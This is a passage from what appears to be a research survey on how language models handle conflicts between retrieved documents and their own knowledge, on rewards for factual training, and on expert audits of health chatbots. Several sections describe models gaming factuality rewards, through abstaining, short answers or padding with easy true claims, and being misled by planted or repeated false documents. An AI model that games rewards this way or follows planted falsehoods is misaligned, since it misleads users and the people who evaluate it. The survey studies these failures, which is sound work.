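| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The paper's abstract says that models override their own correct knowledge over 60% of the time, but only the two GPT models did so. All six models tested are from 2024 or earlier. The standard prompt told them to use the document, so some of the overrides came from following that instruction.

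Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but Opus accepted only half as many wrong ones. Opus was therefore better at telling which documents to reject, not just less likely to accept documents in general, at least when the errors were as varied as these.

The model was much more likely to accept a small error in a document than a large one. From memory, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. When given a document with the correct dose of 30 mg, it answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the document to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

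The model's confidence in its own answer also mattered. Each 10-point rise in that answer's probability lowered the model's chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. If popular misconceptions behave the same way, models will be least likely to follow a correct document where the false answer is most common. Neither ClashEval nor Jeripity Venkata's experiment tested this, because their questions covered things like census years and film directors, about which there are few popular misconceptions.

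Wu and colleagues used this confidence to choose between the two answers. The model answers once with the document and once without, and the program keeps the answer whose probability ranks higher among answers produced the same way. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also stuck to a wrong answer more often when the document was right (8.5% instead of 2.1%). The method improves overall accuracy on ClashEval, where the great majority of documents are wrong, but it might reduce accuracy in a hospital with a well-kept library of guidelines.

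### A decision rule for two sources

Pham and Tran turn this last point into a general argument. Suppose the document and the model give different answers, so at most one of them is right. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is the document:

odds = (how often the document is right in such conflicts / how often the model is right) × (probability of the evidence if the document is right / probability of the evidence if the model is right)

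The paper writes this product as an equivalent sum of logarithms. The first factor is the prior, which depends on where the documents come from and can't be determined from a single question. The second factor is whatever can be learned about this particular conflict.

For example, suppose the model gives the same answer six times in a row, and that this happens four times as often when the model is right as when the document is. The second factor is then 1/4. If documents are right in 60% of conflicts and the model in 30%, the odds that the document is right are 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2, so the model's answer is more likely to be correct. With the same six answers, if documents are right in 80% of conflicts and the model in 10%, the odds are 8 × 1/4, or 2 to 1 in favour of the document.

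Most existing systems ignore the prior. Their developers decide in advance to follow the document, or to trust the model's memory, or to use some mixture of the two. Pham and Tran score such a system by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero. If S₁ is its score on right documents, S₀ its score on wrong ones and π the share of documents that are right, its overall score is

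S(π) = π × S₁ + (1 − π) × S₀

This is a straight line in π. A typical document-following method in the tests scores +65 on right documents and −60 on wrong ones. Its overall score is 65π − 60(1 − π), or 125π − 60, so it breaks even at π = 0.48. A system that ignores documents scores the same at every π. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models tested, got 43.4% right and 44.6% wrong from memory, for a score of −1.2.

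| Share of documents that are right | Follow the document | Ignore the document |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −47.5 | −1.2 |
| 25% | −28.8 | −1.2 |
| 48% | 0 | −1.2 |
| 75% | +33.8 | −1.2 |
| 95% | +58.8 | −1.2 |

Someone who knows π can pick the better column in each row. Taking the best of several straight lines at each point gives a curve that bends upwards, which no single line can match everywhere. A developer who tests a document-following system only on good documents will see just the bottom rows of the table.

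The argument assumes that settings differ only in their share of correct documents. Real settings will differ in other ways too. Wrong documents in a medical library are probably out of date, while those on a forum may be jokes, and one kind may be easier for a model to detect.

### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't help

Contrastive decoding calculates the probability of each possible next token twice, with and without the document, and then boosts the tokens that the document made more likely. AdaCAD sets the strength of the boost according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

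This distance is symmetric, so it can't show whether the document or the model's memory is correct. If the document gives her birthplace as Leeds and the model's memory favours York, AdaCAD pushes the answer towards Leeds even if she was born in York.

Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE. The main results come from 675 questions, each paired with four versions of a document made up of linked facts from Wikidata, a free database. One version is correct, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one replaces that fact with a false one, and one contains both the true and the false fact. Since the question stays the same, any difference in the score must come from the document.

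With false documents, AdaCAD's average boost in Llama-3.1-8B was about the same whether the model knew the right answer (0.375) or didn't (0.367). In the 267 cases where the document was false but the model could answer correctly on its own, an ordinary prompt with no special decoding gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, and AdaCAD did so 69.7% of the time. Each was right in only about one case in eight. The ordinary prompt mostly led the model to abstain, and AdaCAD turned those abstentions into errors.

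AdaCAD also had the best score of any method on correct documents, 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the ordinary prompt. That gain makes this kind of method tempting, and someone who tested it only on correct documents would have recommended it.

### A method that uses the prior

Pham and Tran's own system prompts the model for its stored knowledge before it answers. In six separate runs, the model writes short notes on the facts in the document, and notes that recur across runs count for more. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then states the information in the document and its own stored knowledge, and a final program picks an answer, or abstains if no answer is more likely than not to be right.

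The user supplies the prior, which is the share of documents expected to be correct. The final program learned from data in which that share was 25%, so it adjusts for a different share by multiplying the odds of any answer that came from the document by the new prior odds divided by the old ones. For example, an answer with a probability of 60% has odds of 1.5. If only 10% of documents are correct, the multiplier is (1/9)/(1/3), or 1/3, so the probability falls to 33% and the program no longer gives that answer. If 75% are correct, the multiplier is 9 and the probability rises to 93%.

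On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best of the other methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. When half the documents were correct and half were false, it led by 21 points with Qwen but only 4 with Llama. The lead disappeared as the share of correct documents approached 100%, because following the document is then the best policy.

The system also brought no gain when the model's memory had nothing useful to add to the documents. On a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time from memory. The system scored 2.0 on these questions, well below the 11.4 of an ordinary prompt, and it did better the more the user told it to trust the documents. On 1,000 GRACE questions of new types, where the model knew little and the documents were correct, the system only tied with the best alternative.

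On ClashEval, the system beat several competing methods with Llama, but it scored −29.1, worse than the 0 it would have scored by never answering. A method that ignores the documents did better, at −9.5, mainly by abstaining on 62% of the questions. The program that picks the answer had learned from database facts and was badly overconfident about ordinary text, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

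In the mixed tests on GRACE, Pham and Tran set the prior to the true share of correct documents. Nobody running a real search system knows that share, but a developer could estimate it by having experts check a sample of the search results.

### What makes a document persuasive

A model that applies a single prior to every document treats a clinical guideline and a forum post alike. Ideally, it would give more weight to better sources and better-supported arguments. To see whether models do this, Wan and colleagues asked them contested yes-or-no questions, showed them one real web paragraph arguing for each answer, and counted how often the models' answers matched each paragraph.

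Adding scientific references to a paragraph or rewriting it in a more neutral tone made little difference or slightly reduced the chance that a model would side with it. Starting it with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, helped substantially. Relevance influenced the models' answers much more than the features that people use to judge credibility. The test covered models from 2023 and earlier, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, and used one paragraph per side with no named sources, so it doesn't show what happens when one expert source faces several popular ones.

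### One authority against several repetitions

Suppose a government agency is right 90% of the time, a random social media user is right 60% of the time, and only two answers are possible. If two users independently contradict the agency, a careful reader should still favor the agency by 4 to 1, which is its initial 9 to 1 odds divided by 1.5 for each user. It would take six independent users to outweigh the agency. If one user posts the same thing twice, the second post adds no evidence, so the odds stay at 6 to 1, where they were after the first post.

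Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran the closest experiment to this. They used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so the models could have no earlier knowledge of them. Each prompt contained two small tables that disagreed on one detail, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers first measured the probability the model gave each value without any sources, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured again. If a value's probability rises from 55% to 75% when it is attributed to a government agency and the other value to a newspaper, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

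The 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, ranked sources in largely the same order, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users at the bottom. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulation and users with more followers. The ranking presumably comes from training, like the preferences for certain newspapers that Li and colleagues created through fine-tuning, but Schuster and colleagues did not trace its origin.

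They then put one government table against repeated claims from social media, the lowest-ranked source:

| What the social media side looked like | Average shift in preference | Which side models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | The repeated table |
| One table that named both users | 6 points | Government |

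All 13 models reversed their preference when the table appeared twice. Two users who shared one table had far less influence than one user whose table appeared twice, although only the two users could count as separate sources. Repeating the text changed the models' preference even when the repeated table had no source.

Asking the models to assess credibility and telling them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Most models also rarely chose the option that the question couldn't be answered, even though two conflicting invented sources give no firm basis for an answer.

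Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition on the model's choice between government and social media sources from 33 points to 7. The training examples involved only newspapers and individuals, so the model learned something more general than a list of sources. It is unknown whether this would carry over to messy real documents.

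The models had to choose between invented facts without reasoning first, and no commercial models were tested. In at least one case, the initial preference for government over social media was also small enough to overturn easily, since the original Gemma-3-4B favoured the government by only 3 points. A real guideline also contains more signs of authority than a label at the top of a table.

### Paraphrases of a single page

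Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied repetition with real web text. The questions were contested, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For a sample of 200 questions, the model received up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. The documents were either different pages or reworded versions of a single page.

| Model | Changed its answer, different pages | Changed its answer, one page reworded |
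|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Ten rewordings of one page changed more answers than ten different pages did, although they contained less information. With one or two documents, different pages changed Llama's answer more often, but rewordings overtook them as the number of documents grew. Asking models to reason step by step made almost no difference to their answers.

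One reason for caution is that a language model wrote the rewordings. Schuster and colleagues cite work showing that models prefer text generated by language models, so some of the advantage may have come from the style rather than the repetition.

The effect was weaker when the prompt already contained one document for each side. For Llama, different pages then had more influence than rewordings, but this did not always hold for smaller models. Naphade suggests searching for pages that disagree. Removing duplicates would also help, but it is easy only for exact copies, not for a rumour that fifty websites have each put in their own words.

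### False documents in the majority

False claims are often repeated across documents, because a popular misconception is likely to fill most of the search results. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) took 200 questions that each had two correct answers, with one document supporting each answer, and added one to three documents that promoted the same kind of plausible falsehood. Llama 3.3 70B's performance fell by 46% when it read all the documents together, and by just as much when it used Astute RAG, a method designed to cope with unreliable retrieval.

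Knowing the answer only partly protects a model from misleading documents. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested models only on questions they could already answer correctly. In its "Mixed-67" condition, Llama 3.1 gave up its right answer 58% of the time. Misleading documents also made the models' wrong answers look more confident and therefore harder for a user to notice.

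These experiments all planted false documents or chose questions because they were contested, so they give little evidence of how often an ordinary search does harm. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) comes closer to everyday use by testing models on popular psychology myths, with and without passages from a general collection of web documents. Retrieval usually helped. Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths from memory and none with the documents. Gemini's rate rose from 8% to 10%, which may be noise. With retrieval, answers also depended less on how the question was worded. The paper notes that searching social media posts instead of Wikipedia might give different results.

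## Experiments in training on checked claims

Retrieval helps only while the document is in the prompt, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer can instead check a model's answers against documents during training and reward the ones that pass. The goal is for the model to make fewer errors when it later answers users without the documents. This training requires a way to score answers that may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false.

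### Splitting an answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a person can check separately. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two, a place and a date. The score, which leaves out refusals, is the share of claims that a chosen source supports. Freelancers checked each model's biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71.5%.

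The score measures support by a source that users trust, rather than truth in general. It also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong drug dose would count no more than a wrong graduation year.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. The paper's reported error rate of below 2% is the difference between the average automatic and human scores, so a checker that rejects ten true claims and accepts ten false ones would have an error rate of zero. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, yet its averages were further off for two of the three systems because most of its mistakes went in the same direction. Mistakes that cancel out do little harm to a ranking of models, but they matter more in training, where every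 answer gets its own reward.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the method beyond biographies. Its program skips advice, opinions and metaphors, extracts only claims about specific events or states, and searches Google for each one. Annotators used the search results to judge 320 claims and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, a combination that the search results never mentioned. *VERISCORE* counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so only about 6% of the "unsupported" claims were contradicted.

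Papers that use this method often call the unsupported share a hallucination rate, although some of those claims may be true.

### Reasoning models and unsupported claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in August 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore to compare two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The table gives the percentage of claims that were unsupported.

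| Question set | Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ 32B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 26.4 | 43.3 | 25.0 | 34.7 |
| FAVA | 42.2 | 55.7 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| AlpacaFact | 34.3 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 44.5 |
| Biography | 73.5 | 84.5 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
| Factory-Hard | 77.4 | 86.1 | 77.7 | 85.2 |
| FactBench-Hard | 37.8 | 53.9 | 37.1 | 49.9 |
| Average | 48.6 | 61.7 | 45.0 | 55.3 |

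QwQ gave more supported claims per answer than its counterpart (27.3 versus 21.9), but DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer than its own (27.0 versus 30.7). The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy, but they did not test this. Both reasoning models are from early 2025.

### What a reward for precision leaves out

Most of these studies use a training method in which a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward is only the share of claims that are supported, one safe sentence can score higher than a detailed answer. A model can also stray from the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

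Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on preference. The next table shows averages over the six question sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

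| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge preferred it to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

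The paper warns that a precision reward shortens answers, but here the number of supported claims rose, while the answers became less relevant. The 1 added to the denominator may be part of the reason for the rise, since one supported claim out of one scores 0.50 and 50 out of 50 scores 0.98. The paper's main model was trained on precision and preference, with the weight on detail set to zero, so the detail term didn't contribute to the headline gain of 23 points.

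Direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers, reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Humans did not check these results.

### A reward for answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A program collects up to ten web pages for each training question in advance, then picks the passages closest to the model's answer. A language model checks the whole answer against these passages, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. The table compares the results of training Qwen3-8B with this reward and with VeriScore precision.

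| Measure | Original | Precision reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (a judge's rating of general answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The competing reward apparently lacked the preference term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to prevent irrelevant answers, so the comparison may be unfair to it. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, so it is a little less impressive that the model kept its skills.

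Using a general quality rating as the reward raised the unsupported share to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The judge's scores, like those of the human raters who favour familiar text, depended on things other than accuracy.

Much of the improvement on short questions came from abstention. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The trained model abstained on the other 55%. When it had to guess, it was right as often as before, so training hadn't erased the answers.

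The reward alone gives the model no reason to answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, whereas "I don't know" always earns 1 because it contradicts nothing. A penalty for moving away from the original model, also used in preference training, keeps the model answering. At the optimum, right answers and abstentions stay in their original ratio to each other, while wrong answers almost disappear. If the original model was right 20% of the time, abstained 10% of the time and was wrong 70% of the time, it would end up answering correctly 67% of the time and abstaining 33%. Real training only approximates this. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

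### An answer with one false claim

Suppose an answer contains nine supported claims and one that the evidence contradicts. The table compares this answer's reward with the rewards for some alternative answers, using F/(T + 1) for precision and assuming the checker makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Precision reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nine supported claims, one contradicted | 0.82 | 0 |
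| The same answer without the false claim | 0.90 | 1 |
| The same answer plus ten easy true claims | 0.90 | 0 |
| Nine supported claims, one that no page mentions | 0.82 | 1 |
| Five supported claims, five contradicted | 0.45 | 0 |
| One supported claim | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

Burying the false claim among easy true ones raises the precision reward just as effectively as deleting it, while only deletion raises the binary reward. But the binary reward is 0 whether an answer has one error or five. If every answer the model samples for a question contains an error, the model learns nothing from that question.

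The binary reward also favours shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-claim answer is free of errors 35% of the time and a five-claim answer 59% of the time. In biographies, training cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6 but barely changed the number of correct ones (8.8 to 8.6), so most of the dropped claims were wrong.

### Results from other laboratories

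In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition, giving a long answer the main reward only if the evidence supports every claim. In one version of the experiment, the share of correct claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Human reviewers found that the trained models refused about 30% of the biography questions. The model had mainly learned to stop guessing. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

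Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results from a retest in *Only Say What You Know*. They scored answers with an F1 measure that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target, so a model that gains accuracy by leaving things out gets less credit.

| Model | Original | Precision reward | Binary reward | Luo and colleagues' method |
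|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Neither reward made much difference on the two smaller Qwen models. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains from the binary reward on both models, but they used different measures, training data and checkers, so the choice of measure probably explains only part of the discrepancy.

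Luo and colleagues' own method adds labels to the model's reasoning. VeriScore checks each step, and the step is labeled "reliable" if enough of its claims are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on reliable steps. A model trained on these examples labels its steps as it reasons and leaves out what it labels unreliable. The two smaller Qwen models also learned from the 14-billion-parameter one. When the researchers switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable", answers became longer, so the labels did influence what the model included.

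The trained Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter, yet their scores rose. However, GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and judged the results, so some of the gain could reflect its preferences.

### Rewarding what a model can already say

Searching the web for every claim during training is slow, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) check claims beforehand in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, check the claims against a copy of Wikipedia and keep the supported ones as a checklist. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true. During the main training, they reward answers for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it and for making claims that the small model rates as true.

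With Qwen2.5-14B, the FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, precision rose only from 0.685 to 0.704, but recall, which measures how many supported claims an answer contains relative to a target, rose from 0.614 to 0.776. Using only the small model's ratings raised the FActScore further, to 69.6%, but recall on another test, LongWiki, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Using only the checklist produced high recall but hardly improved accuracy.

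After 20 hours of preparation, computing the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. These times differ by a factor of about eight, although the paper gives 5.4.

The method can bring out a verified answer only if the base model sometimes gives it. In the 70/30 example, the chance that at least one of eight samples contains the expert finding is 94%. If the model gave that finding only 1% of the time, the chance would be 8%. The Wikipedia check might then rule out the misconception, but the checklist would usually lack the correct answer. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and present the Wikipedia check as a partial remedy.

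### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

A more obvious approach is to fine-tune the model on verified facts it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

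The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat known ones. As it did learn them, it began to get other questions wrong. Across all the runs, a straight-line formula fitted its accuracy on test questions well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. With an equal mix, a model that has learned only the known half would score 40.6%, and one that has learned everything would score 36.4%. The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown and training continued until the model had learned every one. The model then scored 55.8% on test facts it had reliably known before, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

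All the training answers were correct, so false information did not cause the harm. Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, but mainly because the model has not yet learned the new facts.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak. When they added a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty.

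The cause seems to be interference between similar names. Training on invented places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random identifiers instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after training on a million new facts. A developer who trains a model on new drug names might therefore want to check whether it now makes mistakes about older drugs with similar names.

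### Criteria written by physicians

Checking claims one by one can't reveal what an answer leaves out. A reply about chest pain might contain only true statements but fail to advise the patient to call an ambulance. Physicians can address this gap by writing criteria for a good answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations and physician-written criteria.

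*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how such criteria become a training signal. Each criterion has a whole number of points, and the reward depends on how the answer is judged against each one. For the chest pain question, a rubric might add 5 points for advising emergency care and subtract 4 for recommending a dangerous dose.

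Physicians write criteria once per question, and a judge model can then apply them to any number of answers, whereas people who check claims have to start again with every new answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions with four sampled answers each. At $4 per answer, human checks would have cost about $64,000, and training would have had to wait for them. Automatic claim checking isn't always cheap either. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 long answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each, before they switched to open ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues later cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, using 32 high-end processors.

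Several groups have tried to reduce the physicians' share of the work:

- *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used GPT-4o to write criteria for 20,000 medical questions, four times as many as HealthBench has conversations.
- *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaced separate criteria for each question with reusable ones, and reports results competitive with training on human-written criteria.
- *ConRub-Med* (2026) had three different models propose criteria and kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts, who didn't know which method had produced which criteria, rated the results as more clinically relevant than one model's criteria.

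Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among physicians. Models can share a mistake, as when five of them generated the same nonexistent software package names. A misconception common in training text could therefore appear in all three proposals.

The judge that applies the criteria can also fail. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which judges give high scores for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. When this happens, even well-written criteria are of little use, because the model can earn the points without meeting them.

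### Training on clinicians' corrections

Experts also produce training data as they work. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) fine-tuned three models on the edits that clinicians made to summaries of hospital stays. The models' summaries then matched clinician-written ones better and covered more of the same details, but they included more statements that the patient's notes did not support.

A likely reason is that clinicians knew things about their patients that weren't in the notes. When a clinician adds such a detail, the training example contains a statement that the notes don't support, and the model learns to add unsupported statements. Removing those edits before training kept the improvement and avoided the loss. A correct edit by an expert can therefore teach a model to invent details. A score based only on similarity to the expert's text would not have detected this problem.

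### How far to trust the checker

All the claim-based rewards depend on the evidence given to the checker. If a search for "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" returned only pages that repeat the myth, VeriScore would count the claim as supported and the binary reward would find no contradiction. Training would then make the model more likely to repeat the misconception. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their web pages by searching with reference answers from a dataset of conversations with OpenAI's models. If one of those answers contained a misconception, the search may have returned more pages that agreed with it. A curated source, such as the medical knowledge graph mentioned earlier, reduces this risk but covers fewer claims.

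VeriScore penalises claims that no page mentions, even true ones, which discourages obscure but correct details. The binary reward lets such claims through, even false ones, and so leaves room for invented details.

These reward experiments show that training can reduce unsupported claims about people, places and general topics. None of them used a question set made up of popular misconceptions, so they don't show that training would stop a model from repeating a false claim found in most web text on the subject.

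Some checkers don't look for evidence on every claim. *EAVer* (2026) instructs its checking model to search only if it has medium or low confidence in at least one claim in a group. This reduces the number of searches, but a misconception could pass without a search if the model has high confidence in it.

Automatic checkers can disagree even when they have the same evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One labeled 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, and only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.42 for comments quoted in the answer and 0.09 for comments that the tool had retrieved but not shown. A model could therefore get quite different rewards depending on which checker was used to train it.

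Automatic checkers vary in how closely they agree with people. Song and colleagues' open checker reached an F1 score of 0.84 against their freelance annotators. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels for claims made in peer reviews matched the human consensus 90.3% of the time. *NewsBench* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts on claims in news reports and found only moderate agreement, with an F1 score of 0.69 averaged over the two labels. The judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted, so a reward based on it would discourage some correct statements.

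The experts in *NewsBench* did not agree well with one another either, scoring 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa's. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how many states the evidence has to cover. In *DEER* (2025), two qualified reviewers reached a kappa of 0.80 when they judged whether a cited document supported a claim. That question is narrower, since reviewers have the document in front of them and don't have to decide whether it is right.

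In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts labelled the same five claims using the same research abstracts, and their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of changes to the instructions. *DeepFact* (2026) tested specialists with doctorate-level training by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they had to check, and concluded that unassisted experts are unreliable at this task. A single expert's label is therefore a noisy training signal, and a checker that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

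## Expert audits of public chatbots

In an audit, specialists grade a public chatbot's answers. This measures what users get, but it rarely shows whether a mistake came from pretraining, post-training, the decoding method or the web search that chatbots often include. The results also depend on who chose the questions and how strictly the graders marked.

### Health questions designed to invite errors

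In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI) 50 questions each. Two experts on each subject graded the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The results appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that the experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic.

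*Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, defines a "problematic" answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment, or to harm, if followed without professional guidance. Besides false statements, graders looked for missing information and for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

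The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. One question, quoted in LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*, was which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for cancer, wording that assumes some are. Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Companies have also since replaced the models.

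Half of the questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open, usually asking for a list. The published totals give this breakdown:

| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (125 answers) | 75 | 41 | 9 |
| Open (125 answers) | 51 | 34 | 40 |

A question such as "Do vaccines cause cancer?" contains a claim that the model can reject. A request for a list gives the model several chances to include a bad item, and the request sometimes contains a false premise.

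The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. This may be because health agencies have published many rebuttals of myths about vaccines and cancer, while much writing about diets and supplements comes from people selling them. The audit did not examine training text, so this is a guess.

Grok had the highest share of problematic answers, at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%, but the overall differences between chatbots were not statistically significant. (BMJ Group gives the 58% as Grok's share of *highly* problematic answers. That would be 29 of the 49 in the whole audit, so LBC's version is more likely.)

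The chatbots supplied about 81% of the references requested, but the median completeness score was 40% and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, according to Daily Sabah. They declined to answer only two of the 250 questions.

### Newer models and more ordinary questions

Chatbots have fewer problems with questions that patients might really ask, but the rates are still concerning. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and unsafe answers from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) gives examples from a study of the same four chatbots, including recommending that infants drink water and leaving out emergency precautions for a miscarriage.

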